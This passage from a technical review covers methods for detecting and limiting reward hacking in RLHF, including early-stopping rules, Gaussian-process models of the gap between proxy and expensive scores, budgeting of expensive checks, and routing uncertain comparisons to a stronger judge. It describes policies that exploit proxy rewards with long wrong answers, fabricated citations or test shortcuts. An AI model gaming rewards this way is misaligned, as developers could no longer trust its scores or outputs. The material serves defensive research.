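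*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for cloud platforms that run many customers' training jobs on shared processors. The platform evaluates each job at regular intervals with a downstream test that training does not optimise. If the score falls twice in a row, EvalStop ends the job, keeps its best checkpoint and frees the processors.

The evidence for EvalStop comes entirely from simulation, with score curves generated from formulas and no models trained. Each simulated workload had 200 jobs, and in the main test 80% of them used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the test score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other RLHF jobs, it rose throughout, apart from noise. The rule received a score after every 15% of an RLHF job.

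| Stopping rule | Hacking jobs stopped | Healthy jobs stopped | Hacking jobs among those stopped | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row (EvalStop) | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% | 9.9% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% | 3.2% |
| Stop all RLHF jobs at 65% | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% | 31.7% |
| Stop all RLHF jobs at 50% | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% | 46.5% |

The percentages of healthy jobs stopped must include jobs that used training methods other than RLHF, which the fixed rules never stop. Otherwise, a rule that stops every RLHF job would stop 100% of the healthy jobs rather than 64.5%. Counting only healthy RLHF jobs, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

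The loss rule stops a job when the training loss improves by less than 2% over three checkpoints. It did poorly because the simulated loss levels off at the same stage in hacking and healthy jobs. The comparison therefore assumes that training loss is uninformative rather than testing whether it is. EvalStop, by contrast, receives the true quality curve with some noise added.

EvalStop's accuracy depends on the noise in the evaluation scores. When the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.05, EvalStop caught 88.9% of hacking jobs, and 91.3% of the jobs it stopped were hacking. At 0.12, those figures fell to 69.6% and 81.1%. If the score is a pass rate near 50%, a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 expensive checks per evaluation, and one of 0.12 takes about 17.

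Waiting for two falls also delays the stop. If quality peaks 60% of the way through, the falls appear at 75% and 90%, when only a tenth of the run remains. Evaluating every 5% raised the saving to 24.1% of planned compute, and evaluating every 30% cut it to 0.7%. The team did not report how many healthy jobs the rule stopped at these other intervals. More frequent evaluation makes the true change between neighbouring scores smaller, so noise should cause more false stops.

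The simulation also leaves out runs in which quality levels off, as Wang and colleagues observed. If quality is flat and the noise is independent, any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of falling twice, and the rule would stop such a run about half the time over six evaluations. This would do little harm, since the run was no longer improving, but the developer might wrongly conclude that the policy had begun to exploit the reward model. EvalStop uses only the direction of each change in score. An anytime-valid test of the paired change from a fixed earlier checkpoint would also use the size of the change, and its false-alarm rate would have a known limit.

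Some evidence from real training runs suggests that automatic stopping can help. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward hacking detector to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B against an ordinary reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy won more comparisons than either a policy from a full run or one trained with a KL penalty. The detector provided a warning signal but did not measure quality with expensive checks, so the result supports early stopping in general but not EvalStop's rule.

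## Predicting the gap for responses that were not checked

A developer can estimate a policy's average gap by checking a random sample of its responses with the expensive evaluator. But training reinforces individual responses, and nearly all of those go unchecked. If similar responses have similar gaps, the developer can use the checked responses to predict the gap for the rest. Engineers face the same problem when they can run a coarse simulator thousands of times but a detailed one only occasionally. They use multi-fidelity models to combine the results from both.

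### A scale factor and a discrepancy function

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, combined many runs of a simple simulator with a few runs of a complex one. Their example used two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. For a response x, their model becomes

Y(x) = s f(x) + δ(x),

where Y is the expensive check's score, f the proxy reward, s a scale factor and δ the discrepancy function. The scale factor is the average rise in the expensive score when the proxy reward rises by one point. The discrepancy function covers the remaining systematic differences between the two evaluators, which vary from response to response.

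A noisy proxy has a scale factor below 1, such as 0.5 if half the variance of the proxy reward is noise. *MF-SCBO* (Palazzolo, Binois and Giraldi, 2026) explains that the prediction relies mainly on δ when the scale factor is small, and that a large scale factor indicates that the evaluators use different scales.

The gap follows from the same formula:

gap(x) = f(x) − Y(x) = (1 − s) f(x) − δ(x).

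If s is 1, the gap is the discrepancy with its sign reversed. Otherwise, the gap also depends on the proxy reward. With s = 0.8, a response with a proxy reward of 2.0 has a gap of 0.4 if its discrepancy is zero and 0.9 if its discrepancy is −0.5.

The model assumes that once the developer knows a response's cheap score, the cheap scores of other responses don't help predict its expensive score. *Bayesian learning of orthogonal embeddings for multi-fidelity Gaussian Processes* (2020) calls this the key assumption. It fails for reward models because their scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which the scores of other responses to that prompt help to estimate. The developer can remove the constant before fitting the model by choosing one reference response per prompt and subtracting each evaluator's score for it from that evaluator's other scores on the prompt.

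Kennedy and O'Hagan's original model uses the same scale factor for every input. *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments* (2012) lets it vary with the input, which could help when proxy reward tracks quality among ordinary responses but not among the highest-scoring ones. With few checks, though, the developer may be unable to tell a changing scale factor from a changing discrepancy, because both can fit the same data.

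A developer with three evaluators, such as a reward model, a judge and human reviewers, can apply the formula twice, first from the reward model to the judge and then from the judge to the reviewers. *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives the equations for a chain with any number of levels. The chain works only if the evaluators can be ranked in a single order of fidelity. *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model* (2021) describes five physics simulators that can't be ranked this way, and replaces the chain with a graph. A judge that reads a program and a test suite that runs it may not have a single ranking either, because each can catch faults that the other misses.

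### A Gaussian process over response embeddings

The developer knows the gap only for checked responses. To predict it for the others, Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The developer must choose a mean, usually zero, and a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated.

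A simulator's inputs are already numbers, but a response is text. Its last-layer embedding can serve as the input instead, at no extra cost, because the reward model computes it anyway when scoring the response. A common kernel for two embeddings e and e′ is

k(e, e′) = v exp(−‖e − e′‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where v is the variance of the discrepancy before any checks and ℓ is the distance over which discrepancies stay similar.

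For each checked response, the developer computes the observed discrepancy dᵢ = Yᵢ − s fᵢ. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of checked responses, k* the list of kernel values between a new response and each checked one, and τ² the variance of the noise in an expensive check. The discrepancy of the new response then has

mean = k*ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ d, and

variance = v − k*ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k*.

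The mean is a weighted sum of the observed discrepancies, usually with the most weight on the closest responses. Adding it to s f(x) gives the predicted expensive score. The variance measures the remaining uncertainty about the discrepancy. For fixed settings, it depends on where the checked responses lie but not on their observed discrepancies, so a surprising result doesn't increase the variance for similar responses until the developer re-estimates v and ℓ.

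*On Some Tunable Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Frameworks* (Manoj, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers often have to predict the low-fidelity simulator's output as well, so they add the variance of that prediction, multiplied by the square of the scale factor, to the total. A reward model can score every response, so its output doesn't have to be predicted and this term disappears.

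Palazzolo and colleagues set the noise τ² to zero, which suits a simulator that always returns the same answer for the same input. Human reviews and sampled judgements vary, so they need a positive τ². Otherwise, the model would reproduce each reviewer's verdict exactly, including any mistakes. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan consider a case closer to human review, where real-world observations replace the complex simulator, as in their example of a radiation release at Tomsk.

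### Predictions far from any checked response

In this example, the scale factor is 0.8, v is 1, and the policy generates two responses with a proxy reward of 2.0 each. Response A is very close to six checked responses, whose discrepancies average −0.52, and the noise in each check has a standard deviation of 0.5. A's discrepancy has a variance of 1 / (1 + 6/0.25) = 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2, and a mean of −0.5. A's predicted score is therefore 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.1.

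Response B is unlike any response the developer has checked, so its expected discrepancy is the assumed mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Its predicted score is therefore 1.6. The table adds responses at intermediate distances, all with a proxy reward of 2.0.

| Distance from the checked group, in multiples of ℓ | Expected discrepancy | Standard deviation | Predicted score | Predicted score minus two standard deviations |
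|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (response A) | −0.50 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | −0.44 | 0.50 | 1.16 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 1.30 | −0.31 |
| 2 | −0.07 | 0.99 | 1.53 | −0.45 |
| Very far (response B) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 | −0.40 |

The model's predictions are most favourable where it has the least information. B scores half a point higher than A only because no response like B has been checked. If this prediction were used as the reward, the policy could gain half a point by moving away from the kind of response in which the checks had found a fault.

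A lower confidence bound reverses the choice. It ranks responses by

predicted score − κ × standard deviation,

where κ sets the degree of caution. With κ = 2, A has a bound of 0.7 and B has one of −0.4. A comes out ahead for any κ above 0.625. The cost is that the rule also marks down new responses that really are better, and the developer can only learn which ones those are by checking some of them.

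The bound also depends on v, which the developer estimates from past checks. If those checks included no severe hacks, v will be too small. Suppose B is a new kind of hack with a discrepancy of −3. Its true score is then −1.4, one point below the bound. Lu, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* that errors in estimated uncertainty can severely undermine methods that use those estimates to choose what to evaluate next.

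The developer can also assume a less optimistic mean. The data can move the prediction away from zero, so Palazzolo and colleagues don't consider a zero mean restrictive, but this works only close to the data, and a policy in training moves away from it. With an assumed mean of −0.5, taken for example from the latest audit, B's predicted score would fall to 1.1 and would no longer be higher than A's.

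Embeddings can contain thousands of numbers, and in so many dimensions most responses may be about equally far from one another. A few hundred checks would then give little information about which ones are similar. Palazzolo and colleagues tested their method on problems with 6 to 100 inputs and say that building one model of a whole high-dimensional space is difficult. A developer can first project the embeddings onto a few dozen directions, but the projection may discard the feature that distinguishes a hack. The reward model's own embedding may also lack that feature. If the reward model doesn't distinguish a fabricated citation from a real one, the two responses may have nearly the same embedding, and the Gaussian process will then predict nearly the same discrepancy for both.

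### A regression head trained on the gap

A simpler option is a regression head, a small function that predicts the gap directly from the embedding. In its linear form, the predicted gap is w · e, and training chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (gᵢ − w · eᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where gᵢ is the gap for checked response i and λ discourages large weights. Once the embeddings are on disk, fitting the head takes very little computation. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) makes the same argument for training whole reward models on stored embeddings.

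The linear head is a Gaussian process whose kernel is the dot product of two embeddings. Its uncertainty has the same formula as Zhang and colleagues' measure for reward models, except that the matrix M is computed from the checked responses instead of the preference data. A neural network head can fit more complicated patterns, but it gives no standard deviation unless the developer trains several heads or adds another method of estimating uncertainty.

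The methods differ most on responses outside the range that was checked. Suppose the gap rises steadily from 0.1 for answers of 100 words to 0.3 for answers of 300 words, and the policy starts writing answers of 900 words. A linear head with word count as its input predicts a gap of 0.9. A decision tree predicts about 0.3, the value at the edge of its data. A Gaussian process with a scale factor of 1, a zero mean and a length scale of 100 words predicts 0. The linear head is right if the reward model overvalues every extra word equally, and the tree is closer if the effect levels off, but we can't tell from checks on short answers which is true.

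When both evaluators give only a pass or a fail, a response that passes the cheap test has a gap of 1 if it is a hack and 0 if it is correct. The predicted gap is then the probability of a hack, so the developer can train the head as an ordinary classifier.

Some evidence suggests that such gaps are predictable for language model judges. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) modelled the difference between human and model judgements using 47 features, including word count, sentiment and creativity. On two collections of judged responses, BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena, the judges scored longer responses lower than people did and gave less credit for creativity. For technical queries, the differences were not statistically significant. Reward models usually have the opposite length bias, favouring longer responses, so a correction fitted to one evaluator may make another worse. The analysis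 also used existing responses, not responses from a policy trained against the judges.

### Fitting on early checkpoints and testing on later ones

A gap model has to work on responses that the policy hasn't written yet. If the developer splits the checks into training and test sets at random, both sets come from the same checkpoints, and the test can't reveal how the model performs after the policy moves. A better test follows the order of training:

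1. For every expensive check, save the prompt, the embedding, both scores and the checkpoint.
2. Fit the gap model, including its scale factor and kernel settings, on checks from the early checkpoints only.
3. Predict the gaps for randomly selected responses from the next checkpoint, and compare them with the results of the expensive check.
4. Compare the errors with those of two simple alternatives: no correction at all, and the average gap at the last checkpoint used for fitting.
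5. Add the new checks to the training data and repeat the test on the following checkpoint.

If the fitting and test data contain the same prompts, the model may predict the gap well by learning the reward model's errors on those prompts. A developer who wants predictions for other prompts should also keep some prompts out of the fitting data.

A common summary of the errors is

R² = 1 − Σ(gᵢ − ĝᵢ)² / Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)²,

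where ĝᵢ is the predicted gap and ḡ the average gap in the test set. A perfect model scores 1. A model that does no better than always predicting the test set's average scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero.

R² can fall only slightly when a model fails badly. In the earlier worked example, the average gap grew from 0.15 to 0.55, and individual gaps had a standard deviation of 0.9. A model that predicts 0.15 for every response has an R² of about 0 at the earlier checkpoint and 1 − (0.81 + 0.16)/0.81 = −0.20 at the later one. R² falls by only 0.20, although the model has missed the entire increase in the gap. The developer should therefore also report the average signed error, both overall and among the responses with the highest proxy rewards.

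A Gaussian process's standard deviations also need testing. About 190 of 200 new checks should fall inside its 95% intervals, which must account for noise in the checks themselves. If only 160 do, the model is overconfident, and a lower confidence bound based on it offers less protection than it appears to.

A gap model that fails this test can still help estimate average quality. Its predicted expensive scores can replace the proxy rewards in the prediction-powered estimate, where checking a new random sample of responses with the expensive evaluator corrects the predictions' bias. This corrects only the average, so the predictions can still be wrong for individual responses when they are used to rank or reward them.

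Refitting during training should help the model stay accurate as the policy changes, and a related language model experiment supports this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples to account for changes in the policy. On a summarisation task, a gold reward model preferred the policy's output to the reference summary 59.6% of the time after ordinary PPO and 71.7% after the best version of the method. PPO with only the method's new KL term reached 67.5%, so the retraining probably accounts for less than half of the gain. The experiment corrected the reward model but did not predict its gap from a stronger evaluator.

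### Fidelity regret in genetic circuit design

The works on Gaussian process discrepancies above come from engineering and the natural sciences, and most of them don't involve an optimiser that could exploit the low-fidelity simulator's errors. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) tested learned corrections against such an optimiser on genetic circuits, which make living cells compute logical functions. Each design fills a fixed circuit layout with three or four gates from a measured library. Five libraries from three organisms gave 21,362 designs, few enough to score every one and find the true optimum, which is impossible for free text.

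The cheap simulator uses each gate's average behaviour to predict how well a circuit separates its on and off outputs. The reference simulators measure cytometry quality (which accounts for variation between single cells), growth burden (how much the circuit slows the cell's growth) and response time. Evaluating cytometry quality once takes as much computation as 67.4 runs of the cheap simulator, and evaluating growth burden once takes as much as 2.2 runs.

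Fidelity regret is the loss from trusting the cheap simulator:

regret = (best reference score of any design) − (reference score of the design that the cheap simulator ranks first).

Flynn divides this by the range of reference scores, so a regret of 0 means that the cheap simulator chose the best design and 1 means that it chose the worst. Average regret over 72 combinations of library, layout and reference was 0.369. Regret was at least 0.5 in 25 combinations and zero in only six. A check of the circuit's logic alone could not rank the designs, because every valid design passed. Choosing among them at random gave an expected regret of 0.541.

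The result depended heavily on the reference. In the yeast library, average regret was 0.113 for cytometry quality and 0.801 for growth burden. The simulator doesn't model burden, so the regret for burden comes partly from measuring a different property, not just from measuring the same one badly. A similar mismatch arises when a developer trains a model on a reward for helpfulness and checks it for factual accuracy.

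Optimisation exposed these weaknesses. In searches scored against growth burden, reinforcement learning and an evolutionary algorithm often returned designs even worse than the one the cheap simulator ranked highest. Flynn also had fixed language models propose circuits. When the models received the cheap score as feedback, average regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. Best-of-n showed no comparable rise. In a control, Flynn scored the same proposals against two references. More optimisation raised regret only under the reference whose best design differed from the cheap simulator's, and lowered it under the reference whose best design was the same.

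Flynn then trained gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the reference score minus the cheap score, which is the gap with its sign reversed. The table gives their R² across libraries.

| Test designs | Cytometry quality | Growth burden |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.520 to 0.972 | 0.898 to 0.988 |
| Circuit layout absent from training | −0.036 to 0.887 | 0.780 to 0.976 |
| Top 10% by cheap score, trained on the rest | −1.334 to 0.699 | 0.379 to 0.991 |
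| Top 1% by cheap score, trained on the rest | 0.409 to 0.857 | 0.856 to 0.996 |
| Designs returned by the optimisers | 0.212 (median) | 0.740 (median) |

With a random split, both corrections would have appeared to work. On the designs that the optimisers returned, the cytometry correction lost most of its accuracy. For the top 10% of designs in the yeast library, its typical error was 34% larger than with no correction. The test on the top 1% looks easier partly because the training data include designs up to the 99th percentile and the smallest library drops out. The results for returned designs are rough because there were only 4 to 31 distinct designs per library.

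The burden correction transferred much better. Flynn attributes this to two directly available features that explain most of the discrepancy, so the trees had to extrapolate less. A gap model for language may likewise transfer better if the fault depends on something measurable, such as length, than if it depends on whether a claim is true.

Flynn also used the corrected score as the reward. Every run had the same computing budget, which for the learned correction included 64 reference evaluations. In the next table, 0 means the result was as good as the cheap simulator's top-scoring design, negative values mean it was worse, and 1 means it was as good as the best design under the reference. The *E. coli* columns cover one of the three *E. coli* libraries.

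| Reward | Yeast, burden | Yeast, cytometry | *E. coli*, burden | *E. coli*, cytometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator | 0.007 | −0.720 | −0.724 | 0.155 |
| With learned correction | 0.770 | over budget | −0.479 | over budget |
| Mean of eight altered cheap simulators | 0.065 | −1.011 | −1.925 | 0.149 |
| That mean minus one standard deviation | 0.123 | −2.475 | −2.124 | 0.111 |
| Reference simulator | 0.944 | −2.168 | 0.555 | 0.433 |

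The correction improved on the cheap simulator in both cases where the budget allowed it, but the *E. coli* result still fell short of the cheap favourite. Using the reference simulator throughout was better in both cases, because burden evaluations used so little of the budget. A correction should be most valuable when the reference is expensive, as it was for cytometry, but there the 64 evaluations alone needed twice the budget, and Flynn did not try a smaller number.

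Subtracting a standard deviation helped in only one of the four cases. This is weak evidence against using a lower confidence bound on the discrepancy, because the eight simulators differed only in their parameters and all left out the same physics. Their disagreement had almost no relation to the loss under the reference (the median rank correlation was 0.094 in magnitude). A Gaussian process fitted to reference evaluations would at least contain information about the missing physics.

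A rule that did not model the gap did well. It spent 34% of the budget on reference evaluations of the designs with the highest cheap scores and kept the best of those. On average, its regret was 0.016 above the lowest that any method achieved, compared with 0.305 for trusting the cheap simulator and 0.034 for using only the reference. Flynn chose the 34% using the same data, so the result is somewhat optimistic. Re-scoring also only selects among finished designs, whereas a reward has to guide a policy throughout training.

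The study's reference scores combine laboratory measurements of single gates, and nobody built the complete circuits to check the scores. When Flynn allowed the gates to appear in any order, the worst-case regret fell from 0.999 to 0.123, but regret stayed above zero in all eight combinations that Flynn recomputed in full. The language models' weights never changed, so the study doesn't test how a gap model performs when reinforcement learning trains a language model against it.

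## Choosing when and where to pay for an expensive check

Predictions of the gap can help a developer decide which responses to check, but the right choice depends on what the checks are for. To estimate average quality, the developer needs to sample from every part of the policy's output and know each response's probability of being checked. A search for hacks should concentrate on the most suspicious responses. Checks meant to improve the training signal should go to the responses where the result would change the update most.

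In this invented example, programs that pass a weak test fall into three groups. The last three columns show how a developer would divide the first checks for each purpose.

| Type of program | Share | Chance of a hack | Advantage | To estimate the average | To find hacks | To improve training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar solution | 90% | 2% | 0.4 | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Known shortcut | 8% | 90% | 1.0 | 15% | 100% | 0% |
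| Unusual solution | 2% | 40% | 2.0 | 6% | 0% | 100% |

For training, the developer can discard the known shortcuts without checking them and be right nine times in ten. The unusual solutions are harder to judge, and training reinforces them strongly. GRPO, for example, strongly reinforces a response that passes when most others in its group fail.

Checks made for one purpose can mislead when used for another. In the search for hacks, 90% of the checked programs would be hacks, which would greatly overstate the 9.8% rate among all passing programs.

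*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes CARE, a method for selecting training labels. One classifier estimates whether the provisional label for a prompt is correct, and training uses the most reliable labels as they are. For the remaining prompts, a second classifier estimates how much a true label would help. CARE obtains true labels for the prompts with the highest estimates and drops the others from the update.

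### The value of one check

Suppose a response has passed the cheap test and has a probability p of being a hack. Accepting a hack costs L, and rejecting a correct response costs M. Without a check, the developer would choose the option with the smaller expected loss, which is

min(pL, (1 − p)M).

A perfectly accurate check removes this loss, so it is worth buying if the loss exceeds the price of the check, c.

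With L = 10, M = 2 and c = 1, the developer should check responses whose probability of being a hack is between 10% and 50%. Below 10%, accepting the response has a lower expected loss than checking it, and above 50%, rejecting it does. The check is most useful at a probability of M/(L + M), or about 17%. The most suspicious response is therefore often a poor one to check, because the developer already knows to reject it.

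Both L and M depend on the advantage. A response with an advantage near zero hardly changes the weights, although its reward still affects the baseline for its group.

For a numerical score, suppose the loss is k times the squared error. The expected loss from using the predicted score is then kσ², where σ is the prediction's standard deviation, so a check is worthwhile if kσ² > c. In the earlier Gaussian process example, the standard deviation was 0.2 for response A and 1.0 for the unfamiliar response B, so a check on B is worth 25 times as much as one on A. It is worth even more if the policy is about to generate many responses like B, because the result will improve the predictions for all of them.

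### Spreading checks to estimate an average

For an average, the developer can divide the responses into groups and check a random sample from each. Let group h contain a share W_h of the responses, with a standard deviation of σ_h in the gap and a price of c_h per check. If the developer makes n_h checks in each group and weights the group averages by their shares, the estimated average gap has a variance of

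Σ W_h² σ_h² / n_h.

One more check in group h lowers this variance by about W_h² σ_h² / n_h² and costs c_h. The budget is best spent when the reduction per unit of cost is the same in every group, since otherwise moving money from one group to another would help. This requires

n_h proportional to W_h σ_h / √c_h.

The developer should therefore check each response with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its gap divided by the square root of the check's cost. If two groups have the same standard deviation but a check costs four times as much in one, the developer should check responses in that group half as often.

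Suppose 90% of responses have a gap with a standard deviation of 0.3, the other 10% have one of 1.5, and all checks cost the same. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gives a variance of

(0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 1.5²) / n = 0.306/n.

The best allocation gives

(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1.5)² / n = 0.176/n,

so it needs about 42% fewer checks for the same precision. Instead of 180 checks in the large group and 20 in the small one, the developer could make 74 and 41.

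This saving depends on estimating the standard deviations correctly. If the gap in the large group also had a standard deviation of 1.5, the supposedly better allocation would need 29% more checks than proportional sampling. A new hack among familiar-looking responses could cause this error.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive a version without groups, in which response i has its own probability πᵢ of a check. The estimate is

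(1/N) Σ [fᵢ + aᵢ(Yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ],

where f is the cheap score, Y the expensive one, and aᵢ is 1 if the developer checks the response and 0 otherwise. Dividing by πᵢ makes up for the uneven sampling, since a response with a one in ten chance of a check counts ten times. The best probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared gap, up to a maximum of 1. If the developer first subtracts a good prediction of the gap, this root becomes the standard deviation.

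Checking a response that had a very small chance of being checked can distort the estimated average. Suppose a response in a batch of 10,000 had a one in a thousand chance of a check, and the check reveals an unexpected gap of 3 points. That gap is weighted by 1,000, so it moves the estimated average by 3 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.3 points. Setting a minimum probability of a check for every response limits such jumps.

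Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. The expensive rating was the majority of ten judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rating came from a small fine-tuned Gemma model. With settings taken from comparisons of other models, the method reached a typical error of 0.05 at about 40% of the cost of using expensive ratings alone.

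Much of that saving came from combining the two ratings rather than from choosing which responses to check. On the full set of comparisons, uneven sampling was only slightly better than the best constant rate. It helped more when the team kept only the comparisons where Gemma's confidence was highest or lowest. Sampling based on the true errors would often have done much better, so the main limitation was the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

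### How many cheap scores to buy for each check

The developer also has to decide how many responses should receive a cheap score. Let N responses have proxy rewards and n of them also have expensive scores, with a correlation of r between the two. With the best weight on the proxy, the variance of the estimated average quality is

Var(Y) × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N].

This follows from the formula that Stanley, Coons and colleagues (2026) use for engineering simulators in *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling*. Let c_e be the cost of an expensive evaluation and c_c the cost of a cheap one. Spending is again most efficient when both kinds of evaluation reduce the variance equally per unit of cost, which gives

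N/n = √[(c_e/c_c) × r²/(1 − r²)].

The table shows the cheapest way to reach a standard error of 0.05 when an expensive check costs 100 times as much as a cheap score and the expensive score has a standard deviation of 1.

| Correlation | Cheap scores per check | Expensive checks | Cheap scores | Total cost, in expensive checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.3 | 163 | 2,180 | 185 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 317 | 1,830 | 336 |
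| 0.3 | 3.1 | 375 | 1,180 | 387 |
| No proxy | – | 400 | – | 400 |

A budget set before training becomes wrong as the proxy degrades. In the earlier example, where a policy learned to get most of its wrong programs past a weak test, the correlation fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. If the developer kept the original plan of 163 checks and 2,180 cheap scores, the standard error would rise from 0.05 to 0.075. Restoring the original precision would take more than twice as many checks, and the proxy would by then save only 3% of the cost.

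Getting a proxy reward on a held-out prompt requires generating a response, which can take more computation than scoring it. On training prompts, the responses and their proxy rewards already exist, so the developer can use all of them and ignore the ratio.

A developer who gives the proxy a fixed weight of 1 should abandon it sooner. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that checking every response is best once the average squared gap exceeds a fraction c_e/(c_e + c_c) of the variance in the expensive score. This fraction is 99% when the expensive check costs 100 times as much as the cheap one. A proxy that overstated every score by one standard deviation would exceed this threshold even if it ranked every response correctly, so the team first recalibrated the cheap scores against expensive ones.

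Estimating r also takes expensive checks. Stanley and colleagues warn that engineers often have only 5 to 20 pilot runs, which give unreliable correlations and therefore poor allocations. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the scores follow a normal distribution, a pilot of 10 responses will usually give an estimate between −0.19 and 0.86. With 200 responses, the number Angelopoulos and colleagues used when they had no related data, the range narrows to between 0.39 and 0.60.

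When there are several cheap evaluators, the budget can't be set from each one's correlation with quality alone. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) explains that how much an evaluator adds depends on all the others in use. A second reward model adds little if it makes nearly the same errors as the first.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

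Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use expensive checks to improve the training signal directly. A fast reward model scores most comparisons, and a strong judge, DeepSeek-R1, decides the ones the reward model is uncertain about.

Their reward model reads a prompt with two responses and predicts the difference in reward between them. A difference has no arbitrary constant for each prompt, so its uncertainty is better defined than that of a single score. It is also all that RLOO needs, because the advantage of response i in a group of K is the average difference from the others:

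Aᵢ = [1/(K − 1)] Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ), summed over j ≠ i.

The team built the model from Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on 6,766 human comparisons, showing it each pair in both orders. They estimated uncertainty with a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP). Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its inputs, which helps preserve the distances between them. A final layer turns the hidden state for a pair into a vector φ of 4,096 random features and computes a raw difference g from it.

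After training, one more pass over the data produces the matrix

S = τI + Σ σ(pᵢ)(1 − σ(pᵢ)) φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the predicted difference for training pair i, σ the logistic function and τ a small constant. The uncertainty of a new pair is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀS⁻¹φ),

with λ = 10. It is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and grows for unfamiliar ones, much like the embedding measure of Zhang and colleagues. The model's final prediction is g/u, so uncertainty pulls it towards a tie. This addition lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of two standard benchmarks.

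If u is at or below a chosen threshold, training uses the reward model's prediction. Otherwise, the judge compares both responses and picks a winner or declares a tie, which training converts to a difference of 2 or −2 for a win and 0 for a tie. The threshold applies to distance from the training data, not to how evenly matched the responses are, because a stronger judge can't settle a question on which reviewers are truly divided.

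One verdict may not be enough to stop training from reinforcing a hack. In the treaty example from the first section, the long, wrong answer D led A, B and C by 5, 4 and 3 points, which gave it an advantage of 4. If the judge reverses only the comparison with C, D's advantage falls to (5 + 4 − 2)/3 = 2.33. C's rises from 0 to 1.67, so training still reinforces D more than C. If the judge decides all three comparisons against D, its advantage falls to −2.

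### Results against random routing

Xu and colleagues used the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench to compare this method with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse response has the more attractive style. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Reward model alone | Random pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Judge alone |
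|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.3 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 92.3 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 68.0 | 70.0 | 71.6 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard part | 44.1% of the whole benchmark | 44.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 78.9 |

Counting calls slightly exaggerates the advantage of sending the judge the most uncertain pairs instead of random ones, because the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. The advantage was therefore 1.5 points for equal time, compared with 2.4 points for equal calls.

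The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B with RLOO on 19,456 prompts, each with four responses and therefore six pairs. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 measure win rates against older GPT-4 models, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
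| Uncertain, 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| Random, 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| Uncertain, 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| Random, 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| Uncertain, 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Random, 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Uncertainty routing beat random routing in eight of nine cases, but the differences are small. The Arena-Hard confidence intervals are about ±2 points and overlap for every pair of methods, so even the best result can't be clearly distinguished from training without a judge. The benchmarks give strong evidence that uncertainty routing picks better comparisons, but the evidence from training is only suggestive.

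The experiment also provides little evidence about severe overoptimisation, because the run had only 76 batches and the team did not track the gap between the reward model and the judge as the policy changed.

### Confident mistakes and the random share

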